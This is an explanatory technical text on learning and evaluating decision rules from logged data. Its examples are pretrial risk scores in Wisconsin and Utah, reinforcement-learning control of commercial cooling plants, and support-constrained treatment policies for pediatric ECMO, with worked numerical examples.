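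Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this reasoning to interim data on 1,891 first arrests. When the judge saw the PSA, agreement with its recommendations rose from about 70% to 75.5%, but the overall error rate did not change. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, had found tentative signs that the PSA made decisions less harsh for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

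The same data can partly show how the PSA would perform if it replaced the judge. Among the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the PSA, the judge released 195 people without bail for whom it recommended bail, so their behavior after release is known. If a quarter of them committed new crimes, which was the overall rate, the PSA would have imposed needless bail on the other 146. In another 89 cases, the judge set bail and the PSA recommended release. Nobody knows how those 89 people would have behaved if released without bail, but even if none of them would have committed new crimes, the PSA would have imposed needless bail on at least 57 more people than the judge did.

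Ben-Michael and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more careful version of this calculation. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it for a decision. It too would have set needless bail more often than the judge. That model is now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### Learning a new rule from the worst case

These comparisons evaluate the existing formula. Improving it is harder, because the log has no cases in which the formula made a different recommendation for the same scores. A warning based on counts of similar cases would therefore rule out every change. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes a limit on how quickly outcomes can vary between neighboring scores. Its method calculates the worst outcome that the limit allows for each change, and makes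 the change only if that outcome would be no worse overall than under the existing formula.

Let x be a person's points and a the recommendation, with a = 1 for a flag and a = 0 for no flag. Let m(a, x) be the probability that someone with x points avoids a new violent offense if the formula gives recommendation a. The value of a rule π is

V(π, m) = average over people of [u · m(π(x), x) − c(π(x))]

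where u is the benefit of avoiding a violent offense and c is the cost of the recommendation. The safe rule is

π_safe = argmax over π of (min over m in M of V(π, m))

M is the set of functions m that match the records where the old rule recommended a and stay within the assumed limit elsewhere. We take the inner minimum to get each rule's worst case, then the outer maximum to choose the rule with the best worst case.

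The records determine the old rule's value, so that value is the same for every m in M. As long as the old rule is among the candidates, the chosen rule's worst case over M is at least as good as that value. So if the truth lies in M, the chosen rule cannot be worse than the old one, apart from sampling error.

One possible limit is that m(a, x) can change by at most λ per point. The worst case for leaving someone with x points unflagged is then

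L(0, x) = max over x′ of [m(0, x′) − λ · |x − x′|]

where x′ runs over the scores that the old rule left unflagged.

In an invented example, 94% of unflagged people with 3 points avoid a new violent offense, and λ is 2 percentage points. For simplicity, the extrapolation uses only those people. A violent offense counts as 40 times as bad as a flag, so removing 100 flags is worthwhile if it causes at most two extra violent offenses.

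| Points | No violent offense with flag (known) | No violent offense without flag (worst case) | Extra offenses per 100 people | Safe to remove the flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 92% | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 92% | 90% | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | 91% | 88% | 3 | No |

The method raises the threshold from 4 to 6. If λ were 4 points instead of 2, the worst case for people with 4 points would be 90%, or three extra offenses per 100, and the method would keep every flag.

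Suppose the analyst uses 2 points but the true share without a flag drops to 84% at 4 points. Removing 100 flags there would cause nine extra offenses, which count as much as 360 flags. Using the calculation, the analyst would have certified this change as safe. Like the limit Γ in the stroke example, λ comes from the analyst's judgment.

### What changed in the Wisconsin formula

Because half of the Dane County hearings took place without the PSA, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) could assume a limit on how quickly the effect of showing it varies, rather than on how quickly outcomes vary. This is usually a weaker assumption, because people with more points may be much more dangerous even if showing the PSA changes outcomes by a similar amount for everyone.

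They set λ to three times the largest difference in estimated effect between neighboring scores. This gave 4.7 percentage points per point on the scale for people without a flag and 130 for people with one, which is too large to impose any limit. The method could therefore be used to assess removing flags, but it provided almost no information about adding them.

If a violent offense is treated as between 1 and 11 times as bad as a flag, the learned rule raises the threshold from 4 to 6, which would remove 95% of flags. At 11 times or more, the method keeps the threshold at 4.

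The switch at 11 implies that, in the worst case, removing 100 flags could lead to about nine more violent offenses. By comparison, about 6% of people in the data had a new violent offense. Many people would consider a violent offense worse than 11 warnings that a judge can ignore, and for them the method recommends no change. The more lenient threshold would be attractive only if flags led to detention fairly often.

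The evidence for the limit is also thin. For unflagged people, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated it from those with 0 to 3 points, who are the least risky, and extrapolated to those with 4 or 5. Effects that barely vary among low-risk people could vary much more among high-risk ones. They report that the results changed little when they used multiples other than three, but any multiple would still be applied to an estimate from the same low-risk group. They also used an 80% confidence level, which leaves a substantial chance that sampling error makes the guarantee fail even if the limit is right.

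The method also assumes that judges would react to the new flag as they did to the old one. About 16% of people had a flag under the old rule, compared with less than 1% under the new one. A judge who almost never sees a flag might find its absence less reassuring, or be harsher on the few people who have one.

In a second analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues kept the threshold at 4 and let the points for each risk factor change. They assumed that each factor's contribution to the effect adds to the others, which the data can support because no single factor always triggers the flag. When a violent offense is counted as only slightly worse than a flag, the learned formula gives no points for prior violent convictions. When it is counted as at least five times as bad, the formula assigns the original points. If pairs of factors can also interact, only 28 cases (1.5%) have enough information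 to estimate the effect both with and without a flag.

The method also kept the existing rules in two more realistic versions of the analysis. In one, which penalized judges' decisions to set bail instead of the flag itself, it kept the existing rule at any confidence level above zero. In the other, it kept the table that converts the other two scores into a bail recommendation. The effects of the PSA were too small and uncertain to justify a different rule, which fits the trial's finding that outcomes did not change.

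A rule that is safe on average can still harm some groups. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) addresses this by limiting the expected risk of worse outcomes for subgroups. The paper applies its method to a fixed scoring system that American commanders used in choosing air strike targets during the Vietnam War. The learned system rated most regions as more secure and gave less weight to military factors than the original did. The method replaces a strict limit such as λ with prior assumptions about how effects vary, but these assumptions also have to make up for the comparison cases that a fixed rule doesn't provide.

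### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Judges differ in how many people they release, and researchers can use those differences to recover some of the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues developed this approach in their 2017 paper on selective labels. The Dane County data used to learn the new rules came from a single judge, so researchers cannot apply this approach to them.

Suppose two judges each handle 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 126 miss a hearing. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss one. A researcher ranks the lenient judge's 900 by predicted risk and simulates detaining the riskiest 200. The outcomes of the remaining 700 are known because the lenient judge released them. If only 90 of them missed a hearing, selecting by predicted risk led to fewer missed hearings than the strict judge's decisions, with the same number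 of people released.

This works only if the two judges see similar defendants, as they would if the court assigned cases at random. The judges must also affect outcomes only through the decision to release. If the lenient judge also arranges reminders or transport to court, the 90 missed hearings partly reflect that help. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) note that other studies use release rates as an instrument, which depends on similar assumptions. In the stroke registry, hospitals' prescribing rates failed as an instrument because patients differed between hospitals.

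Even with perfect random assignment, the comparison evaluates the prediction only after a lenient judge has screened people, not how it would perform without a judge. The lenient judge held 100 people, perhaps because of how they behaved in court, and the researcher has to count them as jailed under the prediction too. Suppose the prediction alone would have released 60 of them and held 60 other people instead. If nearly all of the 60 it released would have missed their hearings, its advantage of 36 over the strict judge could disappear. The comparison also can't test a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does.

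### When researchers see the judge's whole file

A randomized trial in four Utah counties offers a rare chance to reduce the problem of hidden information. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Utah judges make the first release decision from documents, without a hearing. They see the charges, a short sworn statement from the police, any criminal history they look up online and, in randomly chosen cases, the PSA. The researchers obtained all of this material for 9,855 cases.

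Utah's judges were harsher than the PSA, whereas Dane County's were more lenient. In 52.7% of the cases where Utah's judges did not see the PSA, they set cash bail although it recommended release. Seeing the PSA raised the share of people they released without bail from 18.3% to 23.6%.

Imai and colleagues use these data to go beyond risk scores, which estimate only what happens without bail. They divide people into four types:

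| | No new arrest with bail | New arrest with bail |
|---|---|---|
| **No new arrest without bail** | Safe | Bail backfires |
| **New arrest without bail** | Preventable | Bail makes no difference |

Suppose that in one group of 100 people, 25 would be arrested again only if released without bail, and 5 would be arrested again with or without it. In another group of 100, the numbers are 2 and 28. Nobody else in either group would be arrested again. Both groups have a 30% risk without bail, so they get the same risk score. But setting bail for everyone would prevent 25 new arrests in the first group and only 2 in the second.

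Nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail, so it is impossible to tell from the data how many people belong to each type. Imai and colleagues avoid needing these counts by restricting how people may value the outcomes. Their restriction makes the values additive, so the calculation requires only the risk with bail and the risk without it, the same two numbers as in the first worked example.

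Estimating those risks still requires assuming that there is no unmeasured confounder. The assumption is more plausible here than with most logs because the researchers have the judges' files, but they also have to capture what mattered in the police statements. They use an open language model to convert the text into numbers and adjust for them. This could miss the detail that persuaded a judge. In Dane County, as in many other courts, the judge also sees the defendant in person, and no file records everything the judge noticed.

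## Cooling commercial buildings: collecting data that operators' habits leave out

Most plants that cool large buildings also run on fixed rules, and their logs have the same gap as the pretrial formula's logs. But engineers can try a different setting on a cooling plant for a few minutes at little cost, so they can collect the missing cases instead of making assumptions about them.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments of this kind from around 2021. Google had already tried learning systems in its own data centers. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes one that learned to regulate a server floor safely within a few hours. Commercial buildings are harder to cool because demand changes with the number of people inside and the plant has several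 chillers to coordinate. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

### Why the old logs were so uninformative

A chiller plant makes cold water, which carries heat out of the building. The chillers, which work like large refrigerators, pass the heat to a second loop, the condenser water, and cooling towers outside release it into the air. A control program called the sequence of operations sets which machines run and their targets, such as water at 42°F. Engineers write its rules from experience and basic physics. The rules are coarse because there are far too many combinations of targets to find the best one for every kind of weather and demand. At one site, for example, the program kept the condenser water target constant.

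The team had less than a year of records from this program. Many settings never changed in that time, and models trained on the records often predicted energy use from the other measurements alone. An ordinary accuracy test does not catch this, because leaving out a setting that never varies does not lower a model's score. But a controller chooses settings by comparing their predicted results, so it cannot use a model that predicts the same result for every setting.

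*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse fault in hotel records. The hotels' automatic controls open a chilled-water valve when a room gets hot. The researchers built a simulator that looked up similar moments in the log, and for some units it reproduced the link between hot rooms and open valves instead of the cooling effect of opening a valve. This is another case of confounding by treatment, with cooling as the treatment.

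To detect such faults, Luo and colleagues listed a few dozen relationships that engineers expected, such as that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy. They took a recorded situation, changed one setting, and checked whether the model's prediction changed as expected. The average error on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a model. To reduce this error, they cut the model's inputs from 176 measurements to 50, even though this sometimes made its predictions less accurate.

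The models still could not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The team solved this by training only on data from periods when their own algorithm had run the plant, although they had about ten times as much data from the old program. They suspected that settings in the old records moved together too closely for a model to separate their effects. *BuilDyn* (2026) also found, in a simulated building, that records from two standard heating controllers covered much less of the range that a learning controller explores than records made by deliberately varying the heating did. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes data center logs as similarly narrow.

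### Trying new settings within agreed limits

The team called its algorithm BCOOLER. Every five minutes, it chose a combination of 12 settings as follows:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations that respect 59 limits on the settings, which the team had agreed with Trane and the building managers.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with sensor readings that have 24 limits of their own. The networks start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so the spread of their predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty.
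3. Discard any combination whose predicted readings, with one standard deviation added as a safety margin, would break a limit.
4. Usually, pick the combination with the lowest predicted energy use plus one standard deviation. In 5% of cases, choose at random, favoring combinations with low predicted energy use *minus* one standard deviation.

Suppose the networks predict 500 kW for a familiar setting, with a standard deviation of 5, and 490 kW for an unfamiliar one, with a standard deviation of 20. The usual rule adds the standard deviation to each prediction, giving 505 and 510, and picks the familiar setting. The exploratory rule subtracts it, giving 495 and 470, and favors the unfamiliar one. The safety margin in step 3 applies under both rules, so BCOOLER risked using more energy but did not knowingly risk breaking the limits.

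The spread among the ten networks' predictions is an imperfect warning, because networks trained on the same narrow records can make the same mistake. If all ten had learned to ignore the pumps, their predictions about the pumps' effect would have been similar. The tests based on engineers' knowledge could catch that error.

Agreeing on the limits took a long time. Managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit they applied. Some limits conflicted, leaving BCOOLER with no permitted settings. The team compared the two controllers' decisions and found that other limits ruled out settings the old program had been using. Trane and the team then relaxed those limits.

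The old program had control by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to let BCOOLER take over. Control returned to the old program automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted setting. Trane or the researchers could also end BCOOLER's control at any time.

The number of chillers to run was set by a handwritten rule rather than at random, because chillers could switch on or off at most once every two hours and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

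### Savings at the two sites

BCOOLER and the old program ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Weather and demand therefore affected both about equally, and over two weeks each controller ran on every day of the week. The analysis left out the first two hours after each handover, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and demand.

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old program at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. It kept sensor readings within their limits about as often. Engineers had tuned the old program just before the experiment, so it was a stronger baseline than a typical plant's controls. Some of the savings came from making the condenser water colder, which used more power in the cooling towers but saved more in the chillers. The old program could not have achieved these savings because it held the condenser water temperature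 target constant.

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these savings. At one site they grew during the experiment, possibly because BCOOLER had more data, but the team was also fixing software and the weather was getting cooler. BCOOLER saved most in cool weather and at low demand, so it might save less over a hot summer. The team did not have time to test the system without its random choices. Retraining the model every day also made the records more varied, so the 5% of choices made at random may account for only part of that variety. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classifies the work as two live field experiments, not as evidence of a lasting rollout.

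### Later systems explore less

Many later projects have tried to avoid experimenting on occupied buildings. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) says developers usually train controllers in a simulator first because exploration is costly. A physics-based simulator can also supply cases that the log lacks. The review describes a controller that was trained on a simple physics-based simulator and then ran a real building for a two-month cooling season. It controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy.

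*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm trained only on existing records from a Chinese data center. The algorithm stays close to recorded settings. It also predicts how conditions change both forward and backward in time, and penalizes settings for which the two predictions are inconsistent, since the physics should work in both directions. The data center's operator let it control 4 of a room's 11 cooling units, then 6, then all of them. Over 2,000 hours there were no safety violations, and the units' energy use relative to the servers' fell by 14% to 21%. That measure leaves out the chillers that supply the cold water. The comparison also relies on two days under the old controls in May, while the largest savings came in October and November, so these figures are less reliable than those from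 comparisons on alternating days.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a controller that kept learning for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. The controller used 20.9% less heating energy than a constant thermostat setting (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%). The occupants reported discomfort three times, once while the controller was first adapting.

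The hotel system has run only in "shadow mode" so far, recording its advice for 104 units while the old controls still operate the valves. This is safe, but the log still contains only the old controller's actions, so it adds no data on the actions that controller never takes. Ali and colleagues accept that only an active trial can show whether their system performs better, and they plan to alternate days between the two. They estimate that measuring a 10% saving to within half its size at 68% confidence would take about four weeks, and a 5% saving about four months.

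### What 5% randomization adds

In this example with invented numbers, a plant always uses warm condenser water, and engineers want to know whether cold water would save energy. There are 10,000 decisions, one every five minutes for about five weeks. Half come at low demand, when the plant uses an average of 400 kW, and half at high demand, when it averages 600 kW.

Under the fixed rule, all 10,000 records are for warm water. They give a very precise average of 500 kW but no information about cold water, and another year of records would not help.

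Now suppose the plant uses cold water in a random 5% of decisions. The log then has about 500 records of cold water and 9,500 of warm. If cold water saves 20 kW at low demand and 30 kW at high demand, the average saving is 25 kW. If power use at a given level of demand varies with a standard deviation of 50 kW, the 95% confidence interval for the saving is about 20 to 30 kW. If cold water had instead used 25 kW more, the experiment would have raised average power use by only 1.25 kW, or 0.25%.

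Randomization also deals with unmeasured confounders. If operators had chosen the 500 occasions themselves, they might have used cold water when they expected a crowd, which would have made cold water look wasteful. A random draw is unrelated to the crowd, whether or not anyone recorded the crowd.

The calculation treats each five-minute record as independent, which is optimistic because water and buildings change temperature slowly. If the plant kept each random choice for an hour, and all the readings within an hour moved together, there would be only about 42 independent trials of cold water, and the interval would be about 9 to 41 kW. Learning about sustained use still requires longer trials, because separate draws every five minutes would produce only about one run of three cold-water decisions in a row.

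Having many settings causes a similar problem. If BCOOLER's random choices were spread evenly over 100,000 combinations, each would have a one in two million chance of being used at any given time. Reweighting such a log cannot by itself produce an estimate for one exact combination. The log is still useful because a model can pool similar combinations, or analysts can study one setting at a time.

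### What the log must record

Engineers may want to experiment more when demand is low and mistakes matter less. Suppose they use cold water 10% of the time at low demand and 2% at high demand:

| Demand | Cold-water records | Average power, warm water | Average power, cold water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 of 5,000 | 400 kW | 380 kW |
| High | 100 of 5,000 | 600 kW | 570 kW |

The simple averages are 504 kW for warm water and 412 kW for cold, an apparent saving of 92 kW. Most of that difference arises because cold water was tried mainly when demand was low. If the log includes the probability of each choice, analysts can weight each record by the inverse of that probability, which gives cold-water records a weight of 10 at low demand and 50 at high demand. The weighted averages are 500 kW for warm water and 475 kW for cold, which gives the correct saving of 25 kW.

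Besides situations and outcomes, a useful log therefore needs:

- **The probability of each available action.** The system should save this when it makes the choice. BCOOLER's model changed daily and it drew its candidates at random, so nobody could work out the probabilities later without the old model and the list of candidates. Luo and colleagues do not mention saving them. Their comparison of alternate days did not require it, but testing a third controller on the same records would.
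- **The advice shown.** As with the Wisconsin warnings, analysts need this to estimate the effect of the advice itself.
- **Whether anyone followed the advice, and what was done instead.** The safety checks in a building's management system can change a command before it reaches the equipment. In the hotel project, tests caught an error in which 78 of 104 units reported that the AI was in control when it was sending no commands. A log with that error would credit the AI with the old controller's results.
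- **The version of the model.** A month of BCOOLER's records from alternate days would mix about 15 versions. Ali and colleagues store each day's estimated savings with the model version and never reuse a version label.

Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* how much detail a log must keep about each situation. Two situations can be merged without harming the evaluation only if each action has the same importance sampling weight, π/b, in both. Otherwise, no amount of extra data can guarantee the right answer. For example, if a plant uses cold water 5% of the time at every level of demand, analysts can evaluate "always use cold water" without knowing the demand. But they can't evaluate "use cold water only at low demand", because that policy treats the merged situations differently. Before simplifying a log, developers should therefore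 decide which policies they may want to test.

### Why this is harder in medicine and courts

A poor setting in a cooling plant wastes a little electricity, and the controller can choose again five minutes later. A poor medical treatment may kill the patient, its result may take weeks to appear, and nobody can go back and treat the same patient differently. In court, random departures from a judge's decisions would jail some people whom the judge would have released.

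Randomizing only 5% of cases also provides much less information when each person has only one outcome. Among 4,000 patients with about 40% mortality, researchers who gave a new treatment to a random 5% could estimate its effect on mortality to within about 7 percentage points either way, compared with 3 if they gave it to half. Medical trials therefore usually expose far more than 5% of patients to each option, which is ethical only if experts are unsure which is better. The vasopressin trial met this condition, and its hospitals alternated between thresholds by month, much as the cooling plants alternated between controllers by day.

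Researchers can also randomize advice and leave the decision to a person. The Dane County trial did this, but it randomized only whether judges saw the existing advice. To learn about a different formula, the county could have randomly withheld the violence flag from some people with exactly 4 points, the lowest score that triggers it. This would have been less drastic than randomizing detention, because judges could still have set bail for those people, but chance would have affected some people's liberty.

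When people can ignore advice, researchers know the probability that someone received it but not the probability that they followed it. Researchers can still reliably compare everyone who was assigned the advice with everyone who was not, but comparing those who followed it with those who did not brings back the risk of unmeasured confounding.

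## Heart-lung support for children: flagging advice the records do not support

Doctors treating critically ill children cannot experiment as freely as engineers, who can fill the gaps in a cooling plant's log by trying new settings. A system trained on the doctors' records will therefore sometimes recommend actions for which it has little or no evidence. It can at least detect this and show a support flag, a warning that operators rarely or never took the advised action in similar situations.

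*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning algorithm with a check of this kind built in. ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation) supports a failing heart or lungs by pumping the patient's blood through a machine that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide. Staff keep adjusting the machine and the ventilator to keep the child stable and avoid brain injury. An international registry recorded only 2,394 pediatric ECMO runs in 2021, so no single hospital is likely to have a large log.

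### Turning 78 children's records into a log

The study used records of 78 children, with an average age of 4.7 years. It divided the records into more than 6,000 hourly steps and looked at four controls: blood flow through the machine, oxygen flow, and the oxygen concentration in the machine and in the ventilator. At each step, staff could increase a control, decrease it or leave it unchanged.

The records did not label these actions, so the researchers inferred them from changes in hourly averages. A change in blood flow, for instance, counted as an action only if it exceeded 10 mL per kilogram per minute. This method can miss real decisions. If a nurse raises the flow from 100 to 112 at half past the hour, the hourly averages are 100, 106 and 112, and neither change exceeds 10.

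The same group's earlier study of these children, *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues, 2026), had a more serious problem. The researchers inferred some actions from the child's own readings, such as a rise of more than 25 mmHg in blood oxygen pressure, so a child whose lungs were recovering would appear to have received an intervention. The later study avoids this by using only controls that staff can set directly.

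In the later study, however, the length of a child's record depends on the outcome. The records cover only the first 48 hours for children whose neurological scores stayed normal, but everything up to the last assessment for those with persistent or worsening injury. The later hours therefore come mostly from injured children, which could make actions typical of later care look harmful.

The reward combines hourly changes in eight measurements, such as blood pressure and lactate, with a score for brain injury. A first abnormal neurological assessment subtracts 5 points, recovery adds 5, and new or persistent injury after that subtracts 5 to 10.

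### How the minimum count works

The algorithm sorts the hours into 100 groups, each containing hours with similar measurements, and makes a simple estimate of the behavior policy by counting how often staff took each action in each group. If staff increased the blood flow in 4 of a group's 40 hours, the estimated probability of an increase is 10% for that group.

An action has support in a group if its count reaches a minimum, which the researchers set at 5, 10 or 15. The algorithm estimates the value of each action by fitted Q-iteration, the method behind the vasopressin rule, but limits how the policy can use those estimates:

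1. Actions without support keep the probability that clinicians gave them.
2. The combined probability of all the supported actions goes to whichever of them has the highest estimated value.
3. If no action has support, the policy copies the clinicians' frequencies.

The algorithm applies the same limits when it estimates the value of future situations, so a high estimate can't depend on switching to an untried action later.

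Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, introduced this rule and proved a guarantee for it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the old one by no more than

ζ = [4·V_max / (1 − γ)] · √[(2/N) · ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ)] − estimated improvement

Here N is the minimum count, S the number of possible situations, A the number of actions, γ the discount factor, and V_max the largest total reward a policy could earn. Raising N shrinks the first term but also leaves fewer actions to improve, so the estimated improvement usually shrinks too.

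For logs of realistic size, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. With 100 situations, three actions, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and a minimum of 5, the first term is about 2,240 times V_max, but no two policies can differ by more than twice V_max. *More for Less* (2023) notes that the formula can be rearranged to give the number of samples needed. Even with the largest possible estimated improvement, the minimum would have to be about 6.3 million. The proof also assumes that the recorded situation contains everything relevant, so that there are no unmeasured confounders. The ECMO study does not claim the guarantee for its own version.

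The rule can still be useful without a meaningful guarantee. Laroche and colleagues tested it on simulated problems, repeating each experiment 100,000 times with new data. It outperformed the other methods on average and in the worst runs.

### Results as the minimum rises

The ECMO researchers split the children into three sets, trained on two and tested on the third. They estimated each policy's value by fitted Q-evaluation and measured how often its preferred action differed from the clinicians'.

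| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| No support limit | −0.18 | 68% |
| Minimum of 5 | −3.04 | 20% |
| Minimum of 10 | −3.56 | 11% |
| Minimum of 15 | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.32 | 6% |

The unlimited policy has by far the highest estimated value, but it differs from clinicians' choices in two thirds of hours, so that estimate depends largely on the evaluation model's uncertain predictions about actions that few children received. The policy with a minimum of 5 scores 1.28 points higher than imitation, about a quarter of the penalty for a first abnormal neurological assessment. Raising the minimum to 10 reduces that advantage by 0.52 points.

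It is unclear how much of the remaining advantage is an improvement on clinicians' practice. As the minimum rises, the policy approaches the frequencies of clinicians' choices within each group, but the study does not report the value of following those frequencies. It compares the policy with a separate imitation model instead.

Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues also combine value and agreement into a "balance score", which is highest for the minimum of 5 (0.65, against 0.63 for the other two minimums). That is a weak reason to choose 5. The score uses agreement with clinicians as a measure of safety, and its scale depends on the best and worst policies in the comparison. The researchers warn that neither estimated value nor agreement establishes that a policy is safe.

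### A worked example with 200 similar cases

Suppose a log contains records of 200 patients similar to the one a doctor is treating, and their doctors chose among four actions. The last column shows how high the true death rate for each action could be, as a one-sided 95% limit, if none of the n patients who received it had died. The limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Action | Patients | Share | Highest plausible death rate after no deaths |
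|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 75% | 2% |
| B | 45 | 22.5% | 6% |
| C | 5 | 2.5% | 45% |
| D | 0 | 0% | No limit |

Five patients without a death are compatible with a death rate of about 45%. With a minimum of 10 patients, the system would flag C and D. That minimum is still low, since ten patients without a death are compatible with a rate of 26%. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 patients without a death.

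Now suppose the learned values rank D highest, followed by C, B and A. The minimum then determines what the ECMO rule recommends:

| Minimum count | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 50 | 75% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

With a minimum of 5, every such patient would get C based on five cases, while with a minimum of 50, the policy only reproduces what doctors already do.

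The 2.5% for C in the third row makes sense in a proof, but it would be odd for an adviser to randomly recommend a poorly supported action to one patient in forty. A real system would do better to recommend B and leave C to the doctor's judgment.

The ECMO counts are weaker evidence than the counts in this example because they tally hours, not patients. Five increases in blood flow could all come from one child on one night. A safer rule would also require a minimum number of different children.

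The groups are also small. Two thirds of the data is about 4,200 hours, which averages 42 hours for each of the 100 groups. If staff changed a given control in 10% of hours, an average group would contain about two increases and two decreases, too few to meet even the lowest minimum. With 20 groups, each would have about 210 hours and more actions would meet the minimum, but the children within each group would be less alike.

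The algorithm also counts staff's past choices separately for each control, although four controls with three options each allow 81 combinations. In some group of hours, staff may often have raised the blood flow and often lowered the oxygen, but never done both at once. The algorithm would treat each change as supported and could recommend the untried combination.

### Estimating and checking the behavior policy

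Instead of counting within groups, developers can train a model to predict what operators would do. The system then flags an advised action if its predicted probability is below a cutoff, such as 1%.

In their earlier study, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues compared three such models: a neural network, a set of boosted decision trees, and TabPFN, a network that its developers had already trained on many artificial tables. For each control, one model predicted whether staff would change it and another predicted the direction of the change. The researchers tested the models on each child after training them on the other 77. TabPFN was the most accurate overall.

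A flag also needs well-calibrated probabilities. The usual measure sorts predictions into bins and averages the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / n) · |observed frequencyₘ − average predictionₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. TabPFN had a much lower calibration error than the other two models.

A low average error does not show that the model's probabilities are accurate for rare actions, which matter most for flagging. Suppose the model gives an action a 3% probability in each of 1,000 cases, and doctors took it in 5 of them. The error is only 2.5 percentage points, but the action would not be flagged at a 1% cutoff, even though its true frequency of 0.5% is below that cutoff. Developers should check calibration separately for low predictions.

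Some apparent checks of the behavior policy cannot fail. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) estimated 6.2% mortality under its model of clinicians' behavior and cited the match with the observed 6.2% as evidence that the model was accurate. But the reported effective sample size equals the full number of hospitalizations, so every case had the same weight. When a policy is evaluated against itself, all the importance sampling ratios are 1, and the estimate equals the observed mortality however bad the model is.

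A careful flag would use both a probability cutoff and a minimum count, because the two can give different answers. If 2 of 20 similar patients received an action, its share is fairly high at 10%, but two cases provide almost no information about its effect. If 40 of 5,000 received it, the share is only 0.8%, but there are enough cases for a rough estimate. The count indicates how precise that estimate can be, while a very low share is a reason to ask how the patients who received the action differed from the rest.

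### Telling an unfamiliar patient from an unfamiliar action

In the worked example, the log contains similar patients, and only actions C and D are unfamiliar. If a patient is unlike anyone in the log, the evidence is poor for every action.

The ECMO rule does not test for this. It assigns each hour to the nearest of the 100 groups, however far away that group is. A child with very unusual measurements could be assigned to a group with hundreds of recorded hours, and the counts would make the advice look well supported. Probability models have a similar weakness, since they produce probabilities that add up to 100% for any patient.

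One remedy is to measure the patient's distance from the center of the group and give a separate warning if it is greater than for, say, 99% of the patients in the log. Another is to find the 200 nearest patients in the log. The patient is unfamiliar if even these are far away, and the advised action is unfamiliar if they are close but few of them received it.

Using nearest neighbors lets a doctor look at the actual cases, but the result depends on how the system measures similarity. If it gives dozens of measurements equal weight, two children could count as similar because their machine settings match, even though one has a much higher lactate level.

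### Readable models of what doctors usually do

A decision tree groups patients through a series of questions, so doctors can see which patients it treats as similar. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) used trees to model treatment decisions for 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis.

Arthritis patients usually stay on the same drug from one visit to the next, so a decision tree can repeatedly split on the current drug. The researchers therefore used one tree to predict whether a patient would switch and another to predict the new drug. If the first tree gives a 7% chance of switching and the second gives a 60% chance that a patient who switches will get a particular drug, the probability of a switch to that drug is 4.2%. With a separate tree for the first visit, the average calibration error was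 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a neural network that used the patient's full history. In sepsis, the trees and the network were about equally well calibrated.

Instead of flagging rare actions after learning a policy, Matsson and colleagues built policies from common ones. The simplest always recommends the most common treatment for similar patients. Others keep the two or three most common, either in their usual proportions or by picking the one with the best average outcome. The results for sepsis, where +100 means survival and −100 means death, show why support matters:

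| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own choices | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Three most common treatments, in usual proportions | 75.1 | 629 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 7 |
| Four reinforcement learning methods | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
| Treatment chosen at random | 97.9 | 1.6 |

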